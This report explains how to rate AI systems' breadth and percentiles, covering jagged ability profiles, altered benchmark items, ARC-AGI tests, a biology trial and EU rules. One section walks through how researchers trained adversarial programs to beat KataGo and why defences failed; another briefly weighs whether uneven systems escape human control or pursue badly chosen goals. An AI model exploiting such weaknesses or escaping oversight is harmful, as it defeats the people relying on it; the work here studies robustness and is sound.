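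### People are uneven too

A critic could say that all these measures hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Ten people in eleven would fail a rule that required at least the median on each of ten abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet asks whether the general factor in human intelligence is general in an absolute sense, or just a broad ability that is still fairly specialised.

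Morris and colleagues accept that people are jagged, so they use the average of many people as the baseline and call a model jagged only where its pattern differs from the typical human one. This makes the comparison lopsided because averaging removes each person's own peaks and gaps. Unlike real people, the average person has a z-score of 0 on everything and therefore a jaggedness index of 0.

An evaluator can estimate this index for real people. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the index is half the gap. About 7% of people would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about 0.3% would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. By this rough estimate, which ignores the mismatch between the two human groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far outside the normal human range and Gemini 3 Pro was merely unusual. On ten tests,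 a typical person's index would be about 0.7, compared with 1.8 for the pure specialist. An evaluator with scores for individual people could calculate each person's index and report where the system falls among them.

Gaps in AI abilities differ from gaps in human abilities in more than size. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted in adult applicants, and so test only for the skills that vary. They can't assume a machine has these basics. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that people are imperfect too, but argues that AI is new in that its failures are local and hard to foresee. For example, a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Such gaps can occur within a single ability, so a profile with one line per ability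 won't show them.

The objection is right about the strictest rules, but it doesn't help the specialist. A machine below the median on two or three abilities out of ten may still be as general as most people, and an evaluator who requires the median on every ability should say that few people would pass. A fairer rule might require an average at the median and a low minimum on every ability, such as the 5th percentile. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, about three people in four would meet that minimum on all ten. The specialist, with a z-score of −3 on nine abilities, would fall below it on all nine, and GPT-5 would almost certainly fall below it on storing new memories.

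## Testing whether a high score holds outside its task

A profile with no low scores can still mislead if each score depends on something particular to its test, such as familiar wording or opponents who all play in the same style. To find out, an evaluator changes that feature and tests again. Four checks are useful, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Check | What it takes | Result that marks the original score as narrow |
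|---|---|---|
| Altered items | Rewriting the questions and rerunning the test | The system's score falls much further than people's |
| Unusual opponents or inputs | A search for cases the system handles badly | The system repeatedly fails on cases that competent people handle easily |
| A new skill | New tasks, and people who have never seen them | Unprepared people learn the task during the test and the system doesn't |
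| The real activity | A field study or a randomised trial | High test scores don't lead to better results in the work itself |

A bad result limits the claims that the original score can support, but it doesn't cancel the score. A system that outscored 97% of contest entrants still did so, even if it can't solve the same problems with different numbers.

### Why a failure can count for more than a pass

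No list of passed tasks can prove that a system deserves a general rating under the Levels of AGI framework, because the system might fail an ordinary task that people can do, and one such failure is enough to refuse the rating. Morris and colleagues still accept that testing can stop in practice once a system has passed most of a benchmark, including tasks that testers added later, because any undiscovered failures are probably too specialised to matter.

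For a single skill, too, failing an altered question is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system's score is equally likely to reflect a broad skill or a narrow one. Suppose also that a system with the broad skill would pass an altered question 95% of the time, and one with the narrow skill 30% of the time. After one pass, the probability of the broad skill rises from 50% to 76%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30). If the system fails instead, the probability falls from 50% to 7%, which is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70).

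People sometimes fail tasks they can do, so an evaluator should repeat a failed task in several versions before concluding that the system can't do it. A pass is evidence only against the kind of narrowness that the evaluator tested for. For example, a system that answers a tax question correctly however it is worded may still fail when a client leaves out half the facts.

### Altered items

The easiest check is to change a problem's details while testing the same skill. An evaluator can replace the names and numbers, reword the problem, or reorder the options in a multiple-choice question. Someone who understands compound interest can calculate it at 4% as easily as at 5%, so a system that can solve only the published 5% version has probably memorized that question without learning the method.

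Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) ran this check on mathematics in *Putnam-AXIOM*. They collected 522 problems from the Putnam Competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, and wrote programs that produced new versions of 100 of them by changing variables and constants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, solved 41.9% of the originals but scored 19.6 points lower on the new versions, a loss of almost half. The other models' scores also fell, though some of the drops were small enough to be chance.

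Past Putnam problems and their solutions are online, so the most likely explanation for the drop is that o1-preview had seen many of them in training. But new constants can also make a problem messier to solve. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by giving both versions to people. Suppose people average 50 points on the original questions and 45 on the altered ones, with a standard deviation of 15 each time. A system that falls from 80 to 54 drops from the 98th percentile to the 73rd. If people's average had also fallen by 26 points, the system would have stayed at the 98th percentile, and the evaluator would know only that the new questions were harder.

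The check also needs enough questions. With n pairs of original and altered questions, let b be the number where the system solves only the original, and c the number where it solves only the altered version. Then:

drop = (b − c) / n

typical random error, if there is no real drop = √(b + c) / n

With 100 pairs, b = 30 and c = 10, the drop is 20 points and the random error is about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 pairs, b = 6 and c = 2, the drop is the same but the error is about 14 points, so the result could easily be due to chance.

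#### Whether newer models still depend on familiar questions

o1-preview came out in 2024, and models have since become far better at mathematics. The drop is probably smaller now, but only a new set of variations could measure it, and nobody should quote the 2024 figure against a model of late 2026.

There is more recent evidence that models recognise test material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025, it presented its puzzles as grids of numbers without explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, takes this as a strong sign that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then training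 on the solutions.

The colours show that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. An evaluator could estimate this by renumbering the colours at random and running the test again. People see coloured squares either way, so their scores wouldn't change.

### Unusual opponents: the attacks on KataGo

Rewriting questions tests only the changes an evaluator thinks of. A program rewarded for beating the system can find weaknesses nobody suspected. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

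KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any professional. To choose a move, it combines a neural network's evaluation with a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions it examines per move. More visits make it stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo:

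1. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't adapt, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It began against an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it started to win.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a simple rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

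The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

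This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. But it loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo in any ordinary sense.

#### An amateur repeats the method

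Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. *Human games*, a page of the researchers' game records, reports that in the other game the capture worked but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

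#### Three attempted defences

It is easy to teach a beginner to spot the ring, so one might expect a program as strong as KataGo to learn it quickly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of teaching it:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way.
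- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. The researchers trained a new program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

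All three failed against newly trained attackers. These are some of the win rates that the two research teams measured:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
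| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the figures don't show a trend. The defences worked against attackers that KataGo had already encountered. For example, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits. New attacks also became harder to find. One won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

But KataGo seems to have learned particular rings rather than the general idea of a ring. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research, that the number of ring positions is enormous because rings vary in size and many other features. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or replacing self-play with methods that expose a program to more varied opponents. No defence published since seems to have stopped newly trained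 attackers.

#### What the attacks do to KataGo's rating

Taken literally, the Superhuman threshold of 100% now excludes KataGo, because at least one person can beat it nearly every time. But its percentile has hardly changed. If one Go player in 1,000 knew the method and always won with it, KataGo would still beat 99.9% of players. The percentile describes results against the usual mix of opponents, so it would fall if more people learned the method.

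It is reasonable to object that the 97% figure came from an unfair test, since no human champion has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them for months. The objection is less convincing for Pelrine's games, because the program lost 14 times, while a professional who lost a large ring of stones once would watch for it in the next game.

How much such a weakness matters depends on how the system is used. A student who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely see a ring of stones, so the ordinary win rate is a good guide. A bank that buys a fraud detector should care more about the detector's worst results, because criminals will look for fraudulent transactions it misses and repeat them.

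### New skills: the later ARC tests

The attacks on KataGo tested it at a game it had practised for years. Evaluators can also give a system a task it has never practised and see whether it learns during the test, as people often have to at work. ARC Prize designs its tests to do this. Small networks trained on the puzzles could solve some of the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize has since released two more.

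ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required more steps of reasoning, and scores fell sharply. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, on its medium setting, scored 53.0% on the first edition and 3.0% on the second. ARC Prize treats scores below 5% on the second edition as noise.

The new puzzles were harder for people too, who needed minutes for each one instead of about half a minute, but they still solved most of them. The average human score is 75% or 60%, depending on which ARC Prize figure one uses. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, suggests that the higher figure is mostly based on the easier practice puzzles. Morris and colleagues used a human average of 64% for ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is rough because the groups and puzzles differed, but people's scores seem to have changed little, while o3's fell by 50 points. By the standard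 for altered items, o3's 53% was therefore a narrow score.

#### An interactive test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

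The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to do well by trying everything. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15, so a system that matched people on the first three levels and failed the last two would score 6/15, or 40%.

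#### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, and ten people tried each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, but a typical person wouldn't finish all of them. If only 30% of people could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would do so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85%. A game that most people can't finish would therefore usually stay in the test.

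The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. If six of ten people complete a level, a system that matches the median of the six is at about the 70th percentile of the ten, because it did better than the four who didn't finish and about half of the six who did. With so few people per game, the percentile is only approximate.

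#### The scores in 2026

At the test's release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, the leading models had reached the top of the scale. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
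| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored two points below Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and 95 points below it on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator with only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would have judged the two models about equal. Similarly, GPT-5.6's high scores in July were good evidence that it could solve grid puzzles but poor evidence of whether it could learn an unfamiliar game.

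Some of the low scores may reflect the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score on its low reasoning setting rose from 17.5% to 98.0% with software that preserved its reasoning. The list of results doesn't state which software each model used, so a score of 2.6% doesn't prove that a model can't learn the games.

The leading models have passed this check. With its reasoning preserved, Astra on its highest setting used an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes on each game's objects and rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. The human testers had no scratch pad, but this disadvantage seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

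#### Preparing for the test

A check on learning works only if the system hasn't already learned the task. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and made them different from the 25 public ones. In an experiment before the launch, researchers built software around a model for three of the public games and then tried it on the others. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it, but on another it scored 0% both ways. A good result on the first game would have reflected the researchers' preparation more than the model's ability.

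Developers could still train a model on thousands of imitation games. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise from 0.5% to 100% came from such training and how much from general progress. Testing the same models on a new kind of learning task that ARC Prize didn't design would help separate the two. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, so even a 100% score achieved without such training isn't evidence that a model could learn a job with no agreed goal.

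### The real activity: a virology test and a laboratory trial

The most expensive check is to measure the activity that the test is supposed to represent. Burnell and colleagues write that tests of mental faculties help explain why a system fails but don't replace trials in the setting where people will use it. In their view, those trials help people decide whether to use the system. Two biology studies show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ.

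The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. The human comparison was demanding because expert virologists answered questions in their own specialities and had internet access. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, which attempted the same core set of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had the internet without them. The core set was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

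#### Why both results can be true

It may seem that one of these results must be wrong, but they answer different questions:

| | Virology test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the task | The model | A novice, with or without a model |
| What the task requires | Choosing correct answers to set questions | Carrying out physical work over many steps |
| Comparison group | Expert virologists | Other novices |
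| Result | The model's rank on written questions | The effect of giving people access to models |

A model's knowledge helps a novice only if the novice notices that something is wrong, describes it well enough, recognises good advice, and carries it out by hand. In the written test, an expert has already done the first two steps. If a novice managed each of the four steps 60% of the time, a model whose advice was always right would still solve only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the novice's problems. Doctors in the study by Wu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, even though they were working in their own profession.

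Given the trial's result, o3's 94th-percentile score is good evidence that it could answer difficult virology questions, but weak evidence that access to such a model would make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Evaluators would need separate evidence to estimate how much a model adds to a novice's abilities.

#### What the trial leaves open

A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, particularly when so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed it about seven times in ten. The novices with AI also had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to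 2.6. The data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or considerable help.

The trial also tested only novices. Experienced scientists might get more from the same models, because they would ask better questions and could carry out the answers, or they might get less, because they already knew what the models could tell them. The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. Models from late 2026 may give clearer guidance, and people have had more practice using them, so evaluators would need a new trial before they could take any reassurance about current systems.

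A study could connect the two results by giving the same people both the written test and the practical tasks. If experts with high written scores also did better in the laboratory, the written test would be a valid measure of practical skill in people. The evaluator could then compare novices working alone, novices with a model, and novices with an expert on call. If the expert helped a great deal and the model didn't, despite the model's higher written score, the test would be missing something the expert contributes. If neither helped, the novices' lack of practice would be the more likely obstacle, and a better adviser of any kind would make little difference.

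## Writing the rating and checking someone else's

Most people who hear about a rating will read only one sentence of it, so even a careful evaluator can mislead them by leaving out an important detail. A standard form helps because readers can see when an entry is blank. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers use model cards, the documents they publish alongside a model, to list the levels it reaches on different tasks, but they don't propose a layout.

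### A reporting form, filled in for a chess engine

Stockfish is a good system to try a form on because nobody doubts that it plays chess well. In this invented trial, an evaluator randomly selects 300 adults who have a rating from FIDE, the International Chess Federation. Each plays a four-game match against Stockfish, and Stockfish wins every match.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
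| Claim | Stockfish plays standard chess better than a stated share of rated adults |
| Task domain | Complete games from the normal starting position, with 90 minutes per player |
| Reference population | Adults with a FIDE rating who have played a rated game in the past year |
| Sample size | 300 people drawn at random, all of whom agreed to play |
| Tools, system | An ordinary laptop, with no stored openings or endgame tables |
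| Tools, people | None, as in a tournament |
| Attempts | One match per person, and every game counts |
| Combining rule | The share of people who lost their match, with no averaging across other tasks |
| Result and uncertainty | 300 wins out of 300, which supports at least the 99th percentile at 95% confidence |
| Failed checks | Can't play if the rules change, unless a programmer rewrites it |
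| Checks not run | An opponent trained to beat it |
| Breadth | One task; unable to take tests of any of ten broad abilities |
| Rating | Exceptional Narrow AI (chess) |

The failed check covers rule changes such as letting pawns move backwards. A person can play the changed game, probably badly, as soon as someone explains the new rule.

The entry for the reference population would matter more if the engine were weaker. Suppose the evaluator lowers Stockfish's strength setting until it beats only half of adults with a FIDE rating. These adults have entered tournaments, which most people who know the rules never do. If they are the best 1% of adults who know the rules, the weakened engine would be Competent compared with rated adults but Exceptional compared with all adults who know the rules.

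#### From Exceptional to Superhuman

Morris and colleagues rate Stockfish Superhuman, one level above the rating on the form. They are almost certainly right, but a random sample can't establish that level.

The evaluator needs evidence from games against the strongest players. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two, and today's Stockfish is far stronger than the engines of that time. An evaluator who relies on this evidence should list it separately on the form, so readers can see that the Superhuman rating doesn't come from the 300 matches.

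Subtracting a person's chess rating from an engine's means little unless enough games between people and engines connect the two rating lists. Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on engine lists, while no person has ever reached 2,900 on FIDE's list, but the engine ratings come from games between engines. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list wouldn't change any prediction about their games.

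#### Zeros and blanks

The breadth entry should distinguish tests a system can't take from tests the evaluator didn't run. Stockfish takes in a chess position and returns a move, so it can't take a vocabulary test. The evaluator should write "unable" for that test and count it as zero. If the evaluator didn't run a test, the entry should be "not tested", with no number.

Confusing a score of zero with a missing score can make a specialist look like a generalist. Suppose Stockfish scores 100 at chess and the evaluator wants its average over chess and ten broad abilities. Counting the ten missing scores as zeros gives an average of 100 / 11, or about 9, while leaving them out gives 100.

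### The same result in two sentences

A newspaper could report the trial like this:

> AI now smarter than 99% of humans, study finds

The number is correct, but the headline replaces chess with intelligence and rated players with humans. It also gives no sign that the system can do only one thing. A sound sentence takes more words:

> Stockfish won a match against each of 300 randomly chosen adults with an international chess rating, which puts it above at least 99% of such players (95% confidence), but it can only play chess.

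When there is room for only a label, "Exceptional Narrow AI (chess)" includes both the column and the task. The evaluator should repeat the breadth beside every percentile, including in charts and summaries, because people copy numbers without the surrounding text.

Morris and colleagues think that showing people how uneven a system's abilities are will make the system easier to use, but they accept that it might confuse people instead. An evaluator can easily check by showing the sentence to a few people outside the project and asking whether the system could summarise a letter. If several say yes, the sentence needs rewriting.

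### Auditing someone else's percentile

A reader usually sees a shortened version of someone else's claim and has to work out what was omitted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. These are the most useful gaps to check first, but there are others.

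| Fault | Sign in the published claim | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unnamed people | "Humans" or "test-takers", with no date or description | Who took the test, when, and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Too few people | A 99th percentile from a few dozen people, or no sample size | The number tested and the number the system beat |
| Raw score treated as a percentile | A percentage of correct answers, with no human scores | The human average and standard deviation |
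| Tasks narrower than the claim | The benchmark's name ("reasoning", "law") in place of a description | Sample questions, and the kinds of task left out |
| Unequal conditions | A list of tools for the system but none for the people | The same details for both |
| Best of several attempts | "Up to", "best result" or "high-compute setting" | The score from one ordinary attempt |
| Gaps hidden in a total | One overall figure | The score on each ability, especially the lowest |
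| Familiar questions | Only public questions, published before the system | Results on altered or private questions |
| Missing breadth | "Expert" or "Superhuman" without a task, "Narrow" or "AGI" | What the system failed or couldn't attempt |
| Interested judge | The developer chose the test, ran it and set the threshold | A repeat of the test by someone else |

A reader could spot at least three of these signs in the Stockfish headline without opening the study. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10% of test takers" on the bar exam would have failed on the first row.

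A fault matters only if correcting it could change the conclusion. Suppose a company reports that its system beat 38 of 40 accountants, "placing it at the 95th percentile". The sample is too small to support that claim. A system that beats only 85% of accountants would still beat 38 or more out of 40 nearly 5% of the time, so the result supports a claim to about the 85th percentile at 95% confidence. This lowers the rating from Expert to Competent. If the company had claimed only that its system was better than most accountants, the small sample would have made no difference.

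Correcting a fault can also raise a rating. If the people had references and the system didn't, its percentile may be too low for a workplace where both would have them.

The last row requires the most judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a definition isn't false just because the company that proposed it would profit from a particular answer, but that this interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. The same applies to test results. The developer's interest hardly matters when anyone can check the result, as with the record of a chess game. If the score comes from a private test with a threshold the developer chose, a reader should wait for an outside result before relying on the score.

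### Existing rules for what counts as general

The form has an entry for breadth, but someone still has to decide when a system is broad enough to be called general. Several organisations and researchers have written rules for this. None of the rules below would count a chess engine as general, but they differ on whether a product made of many narrow tools qualifies.

#### The EU's "significant generality" test

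The EU's AI Act gives companies that supply "general-purpose AI models" legal duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it sets no minimum score for either phrase.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a working test with two parts:

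1. Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission judged that it couldn't list every task a general model should perform, and it wanted a test that companies could apply easily. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality. The threshold is the amount of compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Such a model would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The Commission included the second part because a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

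Neither part measures breadth directly, since a company can use any amount of computing on one skill. Under the guidelines, breadth therefore overrides both parts. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks isn't general-purpose, even if it passes them, and a model that is competent at a wide range of tasks is general-purpose even if it fails them.

The Commission's examples show how this works for single-task models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

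| Model trained only to | Passes the two-part test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Generate music with lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, if it can only make music |
| Play chess or video games | No, if it can't generate language, images or video | No |
| Model the weather | No, for the same reason | No |

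The speech transcriber might transcribe better than any typist, and it passes both parts of the test, yet the Commission would still exclude it. The test is less helpful for borderline systems, because the guidelines don't specify how many tasks make a "wide range". They allow for benchmarks to be used in future.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The July 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published at the end of that month, still gives the threshold as 10²³. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't meet their duties.

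Suppose a company sells an app whose menu offers a chess engine, a speech transcriber, a weather model and a program that sharpens images. Each is a separate model of a kind the Commission excludes. The Act's term for whole products, "general-purpose AI system", covers only those based on a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, the app doesn't qualify, and adding a hundred more such tools wouldn't change that. If the company replaced the menu with a general language model that picked the right tool, the app probably would qualify, because it would then rely on a general-purpose model.

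This makes sense for a law that imposes duties on suppliers of models that other companies build on, but it is less useful for describing what a customer can do with the app.

#### Metaculus's "unified" system

Forecasters need a rule that settles a question even when someone has an incentive to look for loopholes. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires a system to pass several very different tests. A team could try to satisfy it by building a separate program for each test and putting them all behind a single interface.

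The question rules this out by requiring a "unified" system. Its wording, which the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in online notes, excludes a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one task. Under this wording, a unified system could, for example, explain its reasoning when it answers a question, or report its progress aloud while it assembles a model.

The menu app would fail, since its chess engine can't explain anything. An app with a language model in front of the engine is harder to judge. If a user asks why Stockfish's move is good, the language model can write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how Stockfish chose the move. An evaluator could secretly replace the engine's move with a blunder and ask again. If the new explanation is just as favorable, the app's explanations are poor evidence that the parts work as one system.

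#### Five grades instead of a yes or no

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade generality on a five-level scale, from systems that do one specialised task to fully general ones. They grade it separately from other properties, such as how independently a system acts. A chess engine belongs at the bottom of the generality scale, however well it plays.

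The menu app would presumably get a somewhat higher grade than any of its tools because it covers four unrelated tasks. The higher grade fairly describes what a customer gets, but it is little evidence of how the app would handle anything new, since the app can't learn a fifth task.

#### What the assembly receives

The Levels of AGI framework gives a fourth answer. Its narrow column includes systems that perform a clearly bounded set of tasks, so the menu app belongs there even though it does several tasks.

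| Rule | Chess engine | Four tools behind a menu | The same tools behind a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | Probably a general-purpose AI system |
| Metaculus | Fails | Fails as a set of separate sub-systems | Uncertain, and it must also pass the question's tests |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Lowest grade | Probably a little above the lowest | Higher, depending on the language model |
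| Levels of AGI | Narrow | Narrow | General, if the language model handles a wide range of tasks |

On a rating form, a grade is more informative than a yes or no, as long as the evaluator also states whether the system is one model or several. This distinction matters when a job needs two tools together, though not to a customer who needs only the four tasks on the app's menu. For example, to check a radio commentator's claim about a chess move, the user would have to transcribe the broadcast with one tool, work out the position, and enter it into another.

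Evaluators can therefore test combinations of tools as well as single tasks. A product with n tools has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, so four tools make six pairs and ten make 45. Some pairs won't make sense as a job, but testing a random sample of those that do would show whether the product can combine its tools or leaves that to the user.

### Low breadth is not low importance

These rules can lead readers to the opposite mistake of concluding that a system doesn't matter because it is rated "narrow". A breadth rating shows how many kinds of task a system can do, not how many people it affects or what happens when it goes wrong.

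Suppose a program that screens job applications wrongly rejects 2% of a million applicants a year, or 20,000 people. Suppose also that a general assistant makes mistakes on 10% of the 1,000 tasks a small research team gives it. That is 100 errors, some of which the team will probably catch. An official should inspect the screening program first, even though the assistant is the broader system.

EU law avoids this mistake because it also regulates AI by its use. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a tool that filters and ranks job candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027. The July 2026 amendments ban another kind of narrow tool, apps that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply.

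Narrow systems can also be very useful. Morris and colleagues give training with a chess program as an example of people and AI working together as equals. They also list a sophisticated recommender system that chooses most of a person's entertainment, which they say Expert Narrow AI would probably make possible. The risks they name at that stage include radicalisation and targeted manipulation, neither of which requires a system that can do more than recommend.

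#### Do the gaps make a narrow system safer?

Morris and colleagues reasonably argue in their jaggedness paper that a highly uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps, which would make it less likely to escape human control than an evenly capable one. Planning a complex attack usually takes several skills together, such as reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. The paper also suggests that models whose general abilities remain at the Emerging level are less likely to transform society, even if they are very strong in a few areas.

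But the paper raises an opposite concern, the "Golem Problem". A system with superhuman ability in one area and little common sense may pursue a badly chosen goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how unevenness relates to real risks, so evaluators can't use a jaggedness index to tell which effect is larger.

Gaps in a system's abilities matter most when it acts alone, because a skilled user can supply what it lacks. A program that finds weaknesses in software but can't plan an attack would be of limited use to someone with no technical knowledge. An experienced criminal already knows how to plan one and may need only the weaknesses. The evaluator should therefore judge the danger by the combined abilities of the system and its likely users.

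The order in which a system gains its abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Learning the chemistry might raise its breadth rating only slightly, but it would give the developers good reason to change who could use the model.

An evaluator can guard against this mistake by adding a separate entry for the stakes to the form, covering where people will use the system, how many decisions it will affect, what harm an error would do, and which missing skills its users could provide. When Stockfish is used as a training partner, a mistake loses someone a game. For the program that screens job applications, the breadth entry might also read "one task", but the stakes entry would show that 20,000 people a year could wrongly lose a chance at a job.
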